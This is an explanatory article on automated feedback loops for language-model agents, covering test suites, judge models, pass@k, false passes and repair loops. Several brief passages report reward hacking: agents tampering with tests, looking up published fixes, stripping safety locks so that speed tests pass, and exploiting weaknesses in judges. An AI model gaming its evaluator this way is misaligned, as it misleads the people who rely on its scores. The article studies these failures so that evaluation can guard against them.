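# Automated feedback loops for improving language model agents toward well-specified objectives

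## What an automated feedback loop is

An automated feedback loop is a set-up in which an AI system produces some work, a program or a second AI system scores it, and the first system uses the result to do better, with no person judging each round. The AI systems run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write text, including computer code. A language model only writes on its own, but it becomes an *agent* when a surrounding program lets it work in steps with tools, so that it can edit files, run programs and read the output. The *harness* is that surrounding program together with the model's instructions and any stored notes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

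Most of these loops write software, because running a program is a cheap way to find out whether it works.

### A small example

Suppose a programmer wants a function that reads the dates her customers type and returns them in the form 2026-03-05. She writes a paragraph of instructions and four tests. Each test calls the function on one string and checks whether the answer is right. The strings are "2026-03-05", "5 March 2026", "5 Mar 2026" and "31 February 2026", and the function should reject the last one.

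In the first round the agent writes a function that handles the numeric form and full month names, then runs the tests. Two pass, and the third stops with the message "unknown month 'Mar'". In the second round the agent adds the short month names and runs the tests again. The third passes, but the fourth fails because the function returned 2026-02-31 where the test expected an error. In the third round the agent adds a check on the length of each month, all four tests pass, and the agent stops.

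The programmer did nothing during those three rounds. She had already used her judgement to write the instructions and tests. The failure messages also mattered because each one showed the agent where to look, which a bare "fail" would not have done.

### The loop in general

Call each version of the work a *candidate*, and write x₁ for the first, x₂ for the second and so on. Whatever scores a candidate automatically is the *evaluator*. After round t it returns feedback fₜ, which contains a score or a verdict and often an error message or a written criticism as well. The agent A then produces the next candidate from the task's instructions and from what has happened so far:

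xₜ₊₁ = A(instructions; x₁, f₁, …, xₜ, fₜ)

This is a loop because new candidates depend on earlier ones and their feedback. Sampling a hundred independent attempts and keeping the best one also requires an evaluator, but it is not a loop because the feedback on one attempt doesn't affect later attempts.

Few systems pass the whole history to the next round. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026), a language model proposes about 90 new categories per round for sorting the records in a dataset, and a prediction program then tests them. The model's next prompt contains the best categories so far, a list of everything already tried (to prevent duplicates) and written guidance based on the current prediction errors. The agent in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) gets its current candidate's average score and a folder that may contain the feedback and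 the earlier candidates it came from. The agent is told to improve the candidate and end the session without evaluating the change. A separate process scores the result and calls the agent again.

An agent that receives feedback may still use it poorly. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) tested 19 model configurations on text-writing tasks with feedback that was always complete and correct. In the failed runs, the model often returned to outputs it had already produced.

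Every loop also needs a stopping rule. The loop in the example stopped when all tests passed. Others use a score threshold, a budget or both. According to Anthropic's documentation, the `/goal` command in Claude Code, a coding agent, has a model check after each turn whether the user's condition holds. If it doesn't, the agent starts another turn.

That command illustrates the two nested loops that the programmer Ronacher (2026) distinguishes in *The Coming Loop*. In the inner loop, which every coding agent has, the model calls a tool, reads the result and calls another until it judges the task complete. In the outer loop, the harness decides whether the task is actually complete and, if not, continues the session or starts a new one.

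### Goal, objective and evaluator

The *goal* is what the person who set the task wants. The *objective* is the goal as written down for the loop, in instructions, tests or a formula. The evaluator scores the work, and may be a test suite or a *judge model*. A judge model is a language model that grades the work, often against a written list of criteria called a *rubric*.

These can easily differ. Suppose the programmer's customers are British, so "03/04/2026" means 3 April. She never thought to write this down, and no test contains such a string. The agent's function parses it in the American order, as 4 March, and passes every test.

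Let U(x) be how well candidate x serves the goal, and R(x) the score the evaluator gives it. The loop tries to raise R but has no access to U, so U rises only to the extent that higher-scoring candidates also serve the goal better. In the example, R is perfect, but the candidate works poorly for every customer who types a date with slashes. R is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) argues that every evaluator anyone can build is a proxy, and that training a model against one tends to widen the gap between the proxy and the goal.

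It helps to know where the distance comes from. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, locate three gaps in software work:

- The written requirements can omit or distort what people want. The slashed dates fall here.
- The assumptions about the environment can differ from the world in which the software will run, as when a benchmark feeds a database predictable values and real users do not.
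- The evaluator can fail to enforce the requirements as written. If the instructions demand correct leap years and no test contains 29 February, a function that breaks on leap years gets through.

A formal proof can close only the last of the three gaps, and only if the requirements and assumptions stay fixed. British customers would still get the wrong month even if the date function were proved to meet its specification.

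A *false pass* occurs when the evaluator accepts wrong work, and a *false fail* occurs when it rejects correct work. *Reward hacking* is narrower than a false pass and means raising the score in a way that does not serve the goal. According to Krentsel and colleagues, a bug that no test catches is only a false pass, whereas an agent has hacked the reward if it removes a program's safety locks to speed the program up and the test workload never exposes the damage.

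One common defence is to keep some tests back. The agent can run the *visible tests* while it works, but the *held-out tests* are kept from it and used only to check the result. A function that stored the right answers to the programmer's four strings would pass every visible test but fail on almost any other string, so held-out tests would catch it. They would not catch the problem with slashed dates if whoever wrote them also forgot about slashes.

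### What a loop can change

The date-parser loop improved the function but left the agent unchanged, so the agent may well omit the short month names again on its next task. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of 108 methods, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) mainly distinguish between changes to the program being built and changes to the agent building it. By that standard, even AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system that searches over candidate algorithms, is only solving tasks, because it produces better algorithms without changing the agent.

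A loop can instead change the harness. Someone might run the agent on fifty programming tasks, let a model read the failures and edit the agent's instructions (adding, say, "list every input format before writing a parser"), and keep the edit if the average score goes up. What persists is text and code, such as a revised prompt, stored notes, a new tool or a different order of steps. People can read these and undo them. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, state the problem formally. With the model M held fixed, find the harness H that maximises

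J(M, H) = the average score over tasks and over runs of the agent

The average has to cover runs as well as tasks because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

*Self-Evolving Agents*, an OpenAI tutorial (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025), gives an example of a loop that improves an agent for summarising pharmaceutical documents. Two small programs check that each summary keeps the chemical names and stays near 100 words, a third check measures its similarity to the source text, and a judge model grades its quality. The loop rewrites the agent's prompt until the combined score passes a threshold, such as 0.8. If it runs out of retries first, it alerts an engineer. A version that passes the threshold replaces the old agent and becomes the starting point for the next round.

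The third target is the model itself. Its *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what it writes. A training program runs the model on many tasks, scores each *trajectory* (the full record of the agent's steps on one attempt) and adjusts the weights to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. When the score comes from a mechanical check, such as a test run, researchers call it a *verifiable reward*. The change affects every harness that uses the model and every later task, and nobody can read it the way they can read an edited prompt. Zhou and colleagues point out that, in general, the deeper a lesson sits in the agent, the more decisions it influences and the harder it is to trace or reverse.

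Changes to the agent also need different evidence. A passing test supports the function that passed it. To show that the *agent* has improved, Zhou and colleagues want the old and new versions compared on later tasks under the same budget B:

ΔJ = the average over tasks q of [s(new agent, q; B) − s(old agent, q; B)]

where s is the performance score. The tasks should be held out, because an agent tuned on fifty tasks may have learned only those fifty. The budget matters because an agent with more attempts will usually look better whether or not it has learned anything. And even a real gain falls short of what people call recursive self-improvement, in which a system's gains make it better at producing further gains. Repeated optimisation does not establish that, as Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, note.

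### Counting successes with pass@k

An agent's results vary from run to run, and a single success rate can hide this variation. The standard finer measure is *pass@k*, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. When k = 1, this is the ordinary success rate.

Suppose one agent always solves five of ten tasks and never solves the other five, while a second agent has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts per task, the first agent's pass@10 is still 50%, but the second's is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9%. The second agent is far more useful to a loop with a reliable evaluator, which can discard the failures. It also produces at least one success on nearly every task for a training loop to learn from. For a customer who gets only one attempt per task, the two agents are equally likely to succeed on average.

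To estimate pass@k, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, run n attempts per task, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and average this quantity over tasks:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that a random pick of k contains no success. With four attempts, one success and k = 2, three of the six pairs contain the success, so the estimate is one half. Chen and colleagues show that the more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, is biased. It gives 0.44 in this example.

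Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The second figure assumes that something can recognise the correct attempt. A further-trained version solved 77.5% when the problems' own tests were used to choose among a hundred attempts, but only 44.5% when the attempt with the highest average probability under the model was chosen instead. Most of the benefit of extra attempts depended on having tests to identify a correct one.

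Rankings by pass@k can change as k grows. On a test of predicting legal charges, Kim and colleagues compared a small model in an optimised harness with a model from the same family, about six times larger, in a basic harness. The small model led by 16 percentage points at pass@1, but the lead was gone by the eleventh attempt. At pass@64, the small model scored 56% and the larger one 60%.

Pass@k is a poor measure of reliability when k is very large, though. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as k grows, the measure approaches the share of tasks that the agent has any chance of solving, however small. Where consistency matters, Anthropic suggests measuring the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

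### History

The idea is much older than language models. Chen and colleagues trace program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, back to papers from 1963 and 1971, and Wu and colleagues relate current self-improving systems to program search and to AutoML, the automated design of machine learning systems. Reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward, supplied the idea of training on a score. Language models added the ability to read feedback in words and write a revision in response. Two methods from 2023 established this approach. Reflexion stored the model's written reflections on failed attempts for use in the next attempt, and Self-Refine had the model criticise and then revise its own output. In 2025, AlphaEvolve combined this approach with the older method of program search by having a language model propose changes to programs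 and an evaluator score the results.

### Why the loops spread in 2025 and 2026

Language models became good enough to work unattended for a while. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that within one year they had gone from 40% to over 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports in which a fix counts only if the project's tests pass. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an early 2026 essay by a researcher at the testing organisation METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.5, the best model measured at that time, had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a human engineer five hours. The length of task that the best models could complete half the time had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer in METR's test suite from 14 to 31, which gave tighter estimates for recent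 models. An agent that can stay on course for hours has time for many rounds of writing, running and fixing code.

At that point the person becomes the slowest part of the loop. In *Closing the Loop*, the software developer Lhotka (2026) argues that the big productivity gain comes from an agent's ability to verify its own work, rather than from how fast it writes. When the agent builds the code, runs the tests and checks the logs without waiting for him, a cycle takes minutes instead of hours.

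Tools for building loops also improved. In June 2026, the engineer Osmani (2026) wrote in *Loop Engineering* that a year earlier, anyone who wanted a loop had to write and maintain their own scripts. By the time he wrote, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both included scheduled runs, separate working copies for parallel agents, and secondary agents that check the first agent's work. He quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code: "My job is to write loops". Research on agents that update themselves grew over the same period. Zhou and colleagues count two such methods for coding agents in 2023, six in 2024, 25 in 2025 and 75 in the first three quarters of 2026, though they selected the papers by hand and caution against reading the counts as growth of the whole field.

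Loops that revise a piece of work are now an ordinary product feature, but Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, found that loops that revise the agent were still rare in practice. They cite a 2025 survey in which only 9% of agent systems used any automated design method, even simple prompt tuning with a model's help. They attribute this to the difficulty of setting up such a loop, because an engineer has to decide what the loop may edit and what evidence it receives at each step, and the best choices differ from task to task. Ronacher, an experienced programmer who expects the outer loop to become more common, wrote in June 2026 that he had not had much success with it for code he deeply cares about, partly because he still wants to understand what he ships.

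## How an evaluator turns an objective into a signal

What the evaluator returns determines whether a loop keeps a candidate, revises it or trains a model on it. The common kinds of evaluator differ in what they return and in what someone must supply before they can run. Supplying it often takes most of the effort.

### Test suites

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and returns a pass or a fail for each test, usually with an error message. A loop that trains a model may keep only one bit, whether all tests passed, while a loop that revises a piece of work also needs the error messages. A run usually takes seconds or minutes of computer time, but writing the tests takes much longer.

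The hard part of testing a program is stating what it should have done. According to *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a test can compare the output with an exact result, check a property, check how several runs relate to each other, or rely on a person's judgement. For a function that sorts customers by surname, a test can check that the output is in order, that it contains the same customers as the input, and that the original list hasn't changed. A test that stores one exact list will reject a correct function that puts two customers called Smith the other way round, even though the instructions don't specify which Smith comes first.

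Training can use hundreds of thousands of test suites, far more than anyone will write by hand, so the Qwen Team takes them from the history of real software. For *The Verification Horizon* it used a pipeline described by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*. The raw material is the pull request, a change that a developer proposes to a project on the code-hosting site GitHub. A useful one comes with a description of the bug, the corrected code and some tests. The pipeline then works as follows:

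1. A language model splits the change into a *test patch* and a *fix patch*. The pipeline drops any change that has no tests.
2. The pipeline restores the project to its state before the fix and adds the test patch.
3. A building agent installs whatever the project needs and writes a script that runs the tests. If the tests are hard to run directly, the agent may write its own. The script returns only a pass or a fail.
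4. The agent runs the script on the old code, where it must fail, and on the fixed code, where it must pass. If either run gives the wrong result, the agent sees this and writes a new script, up to a limit such as 100 turns.

The last step is an automated feedback loop, and it raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94% on a held-out set of pull requests. The run on the old code catches tests that pass whatever the program does, while the run on the fixed code catches broken installations and tests that no program can pass. *MEnvAgent* (2026), a different pipeline for building such tasks, uses the same two-run check.

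A script can give the right result in both runs without testing the program, by searching the source code for text that appears only in the fixed version. In a trial on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that distinguished the old code from the fixed code 85% of the time, but only 78% without this trick. The pipeline therefore has a language model read each script and reject those that match text instead of running the program. The team started with about 33 million pull requests and ended up with 807,693 tasks from more than 52,000 projects.

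The two runs show only that the tests reject one wrong program and accept one right program. Suppose the pipeline had built a task from the date parser's second round, in which the old code fails on "5 Mar 2026" and the fixed code handles it. The script would count as valid, but it would also accept a function that handles "Mar" and no other short month. The tests may also check behaviour that the bug description doesn't mention, and a correct fix can then fail.

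### Numerical metrics

A metric takes a candidate and some data or a workload and returns a number, such as a program's running time or the error of its predictions. Unlike a single pass or fail, a number can separate two candidates that both work, or two that both fail, so a loop can detect a small improvement. But the number doesn't explain the result. A running time of 4.1 seconds doesn't show where the time went, so harnesses often add other information, as the feature-engineering loop described earlier does when it turns prediction errors into written guidance.

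Timing a function takes seconds, but if the metric is the accuracy of a model that the candidate program trains, one score may take hours. Many metrics are also noisy. The same program runs slightly faster on some occasions than on others, so a loop that keeps every tiny gain will also keep some changes that only scored better by chance. Measuring each candidate several times reduces this problem but multiplies the evaluation time.

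An evaluator often turns a metric into a verdict by applying a threshold, and the threshold can be wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, reports that some thresholds in its own evaluator were unreachable. An easy precaution is to run a known good program through the evaluator first. If that program fails, the evaluator is probably wrong.

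### Comparison with a reference program

If a trusted program exists for the task, the evaluator can run it and the candidate on the same inputs and compare their outputs, a method called *differential testing*. The trusted program supplies the expected outputs, so a script can generate as many test inputs as the budget allows. Each mismatch gives the agent a failing input and the expected output.

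The agents in *Building to the Test* (2026) had to rebuild a data table, written for one web framework, in another. The evaluator was a set of 222 tests, each checking that the new table matched the original in one observable behaviour. The original passed all 222. There was no dispute about what the instructions meant, because correct behaviour was defined as whatever the original did, including any bugs. This approach is limited because most new software has no reference program.

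An evaluator can find bugs by comparing candidate programs with each other. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) does this with several candidates that a model wrote from the same instructions. If two of them give different outputs for the same valid input, at least one has a bug. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the candidates may have misread the instructions in the same way. For example, every version of a date parser might read 03/04/2026 as March 4 when the intended date was April 3.

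*TinyMonOS* (2026), which describes an operating system and a compiler written entirely by AI, uses another check that needs no reference answer. A compiler translates source code into a program that a machine can run, and this one can translate its own source code. The project does this in successive stages and requires the results to be identical byte for byte. A compiler that makes the same mistake consistently could still pass.

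### Proof checkers

A proof checker takes a statement in a formal language and its proof, and checks every step against the rules of logic. It either accepts the proof or returns an error identifying the step it could not verify. Checking usually takes little work compared with finding the proof and writing the formal statement.

A proof about the date parser could cover every string in a given set of forms, whereas a test covers only the strings that somebody chose. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that tests treat a program as a black box and are less comprehensive than proof checkers, which leads to false passes and false fails. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, treat a proof checker as an evaluator with no false passes, though this guarantee covers only the statement as written. The checker may still run out of time on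 a correct proof, but the loop can then try another one.

### Rubrics scored by a judge model

No program can directly check whether a page is easy to read or whether a report answers the question. A judge model can score such qualities item by item against a rubric, and an agent can use the judge's written reasons as criticism. Running costs matter more than with tests, because every score requires a language model to read work that may be very long. Someone also has to write the rubric and check the judge's scores against human judgments.

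*The Verification Horizon* describes a judge that scores web pages. The judge receives the user's request, the page's full source code, any browser errors, and several screenshots, including one of the page as it first appears and, where possible, one with hidden menus and tabs opened. The rubric for a task has 26 items on average. About 38% of the items concern what the page does and 19% concern its content. The rest cover visual quality, layout, ease of use and technical matters.

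For each item, the judge looks for the relevant code, checks the screenshots, writes out its reasoning and gives a score from 0 to 10. The prompt defines a 10 as a perfect implementation and a 4 or 5 as one with significant parts missing or broken. If the judge writes "partial" in its reasoning, the score must be between 4 and 7. If the user asked for a red button, a blue one fails that item even if it works. If two scores seem to fit, the judge must choose the lower. A stricter version of the prompt adds further requirements, including that the judge confirm the code produces the right result, not just that it exists.

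The Qwen Team calls this judge *static* because it doesn't operate the page. It has to infer from the source code whether a form rejects a bad entry. Judges that operate the page can test this directly, but they cost more to run.

### Scalability, faithfulness and robustness

*The Verification Horizon* compares evaluators on three qualities. *Scalability* is whether the evaluator can score as much work as training requires while using few resources. *Faithfulness* is how fully the score reflects what the user wants. *Robustness* is whether the score stays faithful on varied or hostile inputs, including the output of a model that is continually trained to score higher.

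The paper argues that most evaluators have only two of three properties, which are scalability, faithfulness, and robustness. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they lack faithfulness because they measure only a small part of what people want. Judge models are scalable and can assess much more of the goal, but they lack robustness because a model in training can learn to exploit their weaknesses. Human experts are faithful and robust but too expensive to use at scale.

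This scheme extends fairly naturally to the other kinds of evaluator, though the paper doesn't apply it to them. A metric, like a test suite, takes little compute and is narrow. Comparison with a reference program is as faithful as the reference, but it is hard to scale across tasks because few tasks come with one. Proof checkers are the most robust, but they are also hard to scale because somebody must write a formal statement for each task, and they are only as faithful as that statement.

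These are tendencies rather than fixed properties. "Fairly robust" overstates how well tests hold up in some settings, since the same paper reports agents that tampered with tests or looked up the published fix.

### False passes and false fails

Even when an evaluator has low error rates, a large share of the work it passes can be wrong. Suppose an agent gets 20% of its attempts right, and the evaluator passes 10% of wrong attempts and fails 5% of right ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 200 are right, and 190 of those pass. The other 800 are wrong, and 80 of those pass. So 270 attempts pass, and about 30% of them are wrong.

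If the same evaluator checks 1,000 attempts at a harder task, where the agent gets only 2% right, it passes 19 of the 20 right attempts and 98 of the 980 wrong ones. Only 19 of the 117 passing attempts, or about 16%, are right.

In general, let p be the share of attempts that are right, a the false-pass rate and b the false-fail rate. Then

share of passing work that is right = p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

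A pass multiplies the odds that the work is right by (1 − b)/a. That factor is 9.5 in the example, but when the odds start at 1 to 49, most passing work is still wrong. For 90% of passing work to be right on the harder task, the false-pass rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.2%.

It's tempting to retry until something passes. If the attempts are independent, this doesn't help. Let s be the chance that any one attempt passes. The first pass may come on the first attempt, the second or any later one, so the chance that it is right is

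p(1 − b) × [1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)² + …] = p(1 − b) / s

Since s = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, this equals the share calculated above. Retrying makes it more likely that the loop ends with *something* that passes. On the harder task, getting a pass takes between eight and nine attempts on average, and 84% of the time that pass is false. The case is different for an agent that revises its work in response to an error message, because its next attempt may be more likely to be right.

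When tasks vary in difficulty, retrying can raise the share of passes that are false. Easy tasks tend to pass early, so late passes come mostly from hard tasks, where false passes are more common. Stroebl and colleagues made this argument in 2024 and tested it on short programming problems. They accepted solutions that passed the problems' original tests, then checked them against a much larger set. Weaker models had more false passes among their accepted solutions, and in many cases a weaker model could not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the experiment included a penalty for each false pass, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and for some weak models it was zero. The argument doesn't depend on the particular models tested, which are long outdated.

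The false-pass rate also depends on the agent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) finds that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. This is compatible with the 2024 result, since a stronger model also produces far more right answers. However, a false-pass rate measured with a weaker model may be too low for a stronger one.

To find false passes in SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug reports, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests in *SWE-ABS*. They added tests for code near each fix that the old tests never ran, then had a model write plausible but wrong fixes and added tests to reject those that still passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 fixes by 30 leading agents that had passed the old tests, or about 20%. This figure corresponds to the 30% of passing work that is wrong in the first example, not to the 10% false-pass rate. The top agent's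 score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

One task concerned how Django, a web framework, hands a password to a database program. The new method works only if the password is a string, so a correct fix converts it to one. The old test used the password "secret", which is already a string, so 25 fixes that omitted the conversion passed, though they would break on a password stored as a number.

Stronger tests can make the opposite error and reject correct fixes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), which audits this work, points out that in 53 of the 500 tasks, some of the new tests depended on particular behaviour of the reference fix. Yu and colleagues found these tests and revised or removed them before the main evaluation, but the count of 2,184 still relies on the remaining tests being right.

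False fails get less attention, perhaps because they only waste some time in a loop that discards failures and tries again. In a loop where the agent revises its work, a false fail can lead it to change something that was already correct. In training, a false fail penalises correct behaviour.

False fails can also be far more common than the 5% in the example. In *VerifierBench* (2026), language models wrote programs to check agents' work. The checks that GPT-6 Astra wrote rejected 545 of 1,566 correct cases, or 35%, and some rejected every case for their task, right or wrong. The audit in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* found 28 defects in the study's own evaluator, of which 24 caused false fails and two caused false passes. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model.

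### How well judge models agree with people

The usual way to estimate such errors in judge models is to compare their scores with people's. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team did this for its static rubric judge on 671 web tasks and eight models. It tried two judge models, each with the default and the strict prompt, and first compared the judge's ranking of the eight models with people's ranking. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.81 with one judge model and 0.91 with the other. A second statistic in the paper implies that the judges put 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as people did.

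On individual comparisons, agreement was only 34% to 41%. This looks worse than chance, since a random pick between two pages would match a person's choice half the time. Ties may explain the low figure. The paper's account of the study doesn't define agreement on a comparison or specify how ties count. If people could declare a tie and the judge's averages almost never came out equal, nearly every human tie would count as a disagreement. Some comparisons also seem to be missing, since eight models on 671 tasks would give 18,788 pairs and the paper counts 15,698. The agreement figure is therefore weak evidence about how often the judge picks the worse page.

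An agreement rate can depend heavily on how ties are counted. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. With ties excluded, GPT-5 agreed with the reference scores on which answer was better in 68% of cases. Counting each tie as half right lowers that to 55%, and counting each as wrong would lower it to roughly 23%.

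Most loops need agreement on individual comparisons. A ranking of eight models averages over hundreds of tasks, so many of the judge's errors cancel out. If a judge picked the better of two pages only 55% of the time, it would still favour the better model more than 99% of the time over 671 independent tasks. But a loop that must choose between two versions of one page has only one comparison to rely on, so it would choose wrongly 45% of the time. In the Qwen Team's study, the judge model that ranked models better had lower agreement on individual comparisons.

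Landesberg tested how well a judge could pick the best of four answers. Across 5,000 prompts, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many people would consider acceptable. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, such as some prompts having only poor answers, which don't help the judge choose among answers to the same prompt. The judge's picks captured 21% of the improvement that perfect picks would have achieved over random ones.

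Having the judge compare two answers directly worked much better than having it score each one separately. In a test on 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement that was captured from 21% to 61%. Landesberg cautions that the gains were less consistent when the judge chose among four answers.

Judges do considerably better on single, concrete questions. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 cases in which a judge must decide whether a piece of work satisfies one rubric item. People spent about 500 hours labelling all the cases. Accuracy was the average of the share of satisfied items that the judge accepted and the share of unsatisfied items that it rejected, so always saying yes would score 50%. The best judge on research reports scored 94.7%, and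 a different model was best on coding trajectories, with 89.4%. Measured against the final labels, human annotators scored 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the trajectories.

The best judges were about as accurate as people on single items, but their errors add up over a whole rubric. A judge that is 90% accurate on each of 26 items will get two or three wrong on average. That is enough to reverse the order of two candidates that differ by only one or two items, as they typically do late in a loop.

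The judges tended either to accept partial evidence or to add requirements that the item didn't contain. In one case, a coding agent had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. A user asked for a key, and the agent refused but cited the rule. For this item, the judge had to decide whether the agent had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge answered yes because the agent had kept the key secret.

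*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) also found that how well a judge agrees with people depends on the kind of question. Its judge graded software 0, 1 or 2 on each of 11 aspects of quality. It agreed with the final human grades on whether an aspect deserved a 0 or something better 93.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for individual annotators. On the exact grade, it matched the annotators on only some aspects. A judge like this is probably more useful for discarding unusable work than for choosing between two decent versions.

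A judge's accuracy depends partly on how the loop uses it. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, asking about four or five items in one call made every judge less accurate on coding trajectories, often by ten points or more. Using the majority answer from three to five calls to the same judge helped, but further votes added little because they can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. Three leading judge models made largely different mistakes, with an average overlap of 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. This suggests that a panel of different models could catch more errors than one model voting repeatedly. However, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that adding judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass when the judges share blind spots.

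## Revising one piece of work from test results

The most direct use of a failed test is to fix the work that failed it. The date parser went through three rounds of this, and a large program may need hundreds. The hard part is usually working out from a failure what to change.

### One round, step by step

Suppose the programmer adds a fifth test, which checks that the function turns "29 February 2028" into 2028-02-29, a valid date because 2028 is a leap year. The agent runs all five tests. Four pass, and the fifth fails with the message "day out of range" and a line number.

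The agent reads the message and opens the code at that line, which correctly compares the day with the length of the month. The mistake is in a table higher up, which lists February as having 28 days. To find it, the agent has to work backwards from the error by checking where the month's length came from, or by printing a few values and running the test again.

Then the agent edits the code, and at least three edits would make the test pass. It could change 28 to 29 in the table, which would make the function accept 29 February in every year. It could add a special case for the exact string in the test. Or it could write the rule for leap years. It should then run all five tests again, not just the one that failed, because an edit can break something that used to work (programmers call this a *regression*). All five tests pass after any of the three edits, although only the leap-year rule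 is right. Which edit the agent makes depends on the model, unless somebody adds tests with 29 February 2026, which the function should reject, and 29 February 2032, which it should accept.

The loop stops when everything passes or the budget runs out. Tools differ widely in how many rounds they allow. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026), a study of repair loops, describes one tool that allows three and another that allows ten. In experiments with small models, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that about half of the improvement came by the second round and almost none after the seventh. Stopping that early makes sense for a short function with one or two bugs. But a large program can have thousands of separate bugs, so a later round may be as useful as an early one.

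### What the feedback contains

A test result that says only "fail" rules out the current program but doesn't show what to change. The agent can reread its code and try to work out what happened, but language models are unreliable at predicting what code does when it runs, as *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) points out. An agent with tools can write and run a small test instead, though this works less well when the failing input is hidden, because the agent has to guess which input to try.

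If a program crashes, the error message usually gives the line where it failed. If the program runs to the end but returns the wrong answer, the message gives the expected and actual values, but the mistake could be anywhere in the code that produced the answer. For these *assertion failures*, some researchers add an *execution trace*, which records the values of the program's variables as it runs. LDB splits the program into small blocks and has the model check the values after each one. NExT trains models on traces written into the code as comments. A trace probably does little for an agent that has misread the instructions, since the values will match what it wrongly expects.

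Feedback can also continue after the work is correct. In *EvoCodeBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let models revise their solutions to programming puzzles up to three times, using results from the puzzle site LeetCode. The site reports how many tests a solution passed and, if it is correct, its running time, its memory use and how it compares with human programmers' solutions. The models' solutions became measurably more efficient over the rounds.

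A written critique can cover things that no test checks. For example, a reviewer might notice that the date parser reads slashed dates the American way even though its customers are British. But an agent that follows a mistaken critique may damage correct code. How useful a critique is depends heavily on who writes it, and in the early experiments the model often critiqued its own work.

### Models that criticise their own work

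Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods from 2023, rely on the model's criticism of its own work. Self-Refine needs no other feedback, so it can run without any test.

In the same year, Huang and colleagues found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning when they had no outside feedback. A little arithmetic shows why this is hard. Let p be the share of answers that are right at first, c the chance that a revision turns a wrong answer into a right one, and d the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. One round of revision changes the share of right answers by

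(1 − p)c − pd

This is positive only if c/d is greater than p/(1 − p). A model that starts out 80% right must be more than four times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The condition is harder to meet for a better model, which has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil. A test suite mostly removes the problem because the agent leaves passing work alone, which brings d close to zero, though d rises again when tests fail correct work.

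Recent results are better, though uneven. In *Autogenesis*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models revise their answers to 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The only critic was a separate call to the same model, which was given the question and the proposed answer but not the correct answer. GPT-4o, an old model, went from 95 correct answers to 106, Grok 4.1 Fast went from 165 to 174, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 175 to 174.

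Each of those figures comes from a single run, so a change of a few correct answers could be luck. The revising models also wrote more text than the ones that answered once, so some of the gain may come from the extra text rather than the criticism. Still, Huang's finding no longer holds as a general rule. Self-criticism helps some models on some questions, but an outside check remains the safer basis for a revision.

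### Repairing or starting again

Even with real test results, discarding a failed program and writing a new one can be better than repairing it. A repair attempt often costs more because the model has to read the failed program and the error message, and perhaps write an analysis, before it writes any code. Providers charge for each *token*, a word or piece of a word, that the model reads or writes. Suppose a fresh attempt uses 1,000 tokens and succeeds 30% of the time, while a repair uses 2,000 tokens and succeeds 40% of the time. Two fresh attempts use as many tokens as one repair, and if they are independent, at least one succeeds 51% of the time.

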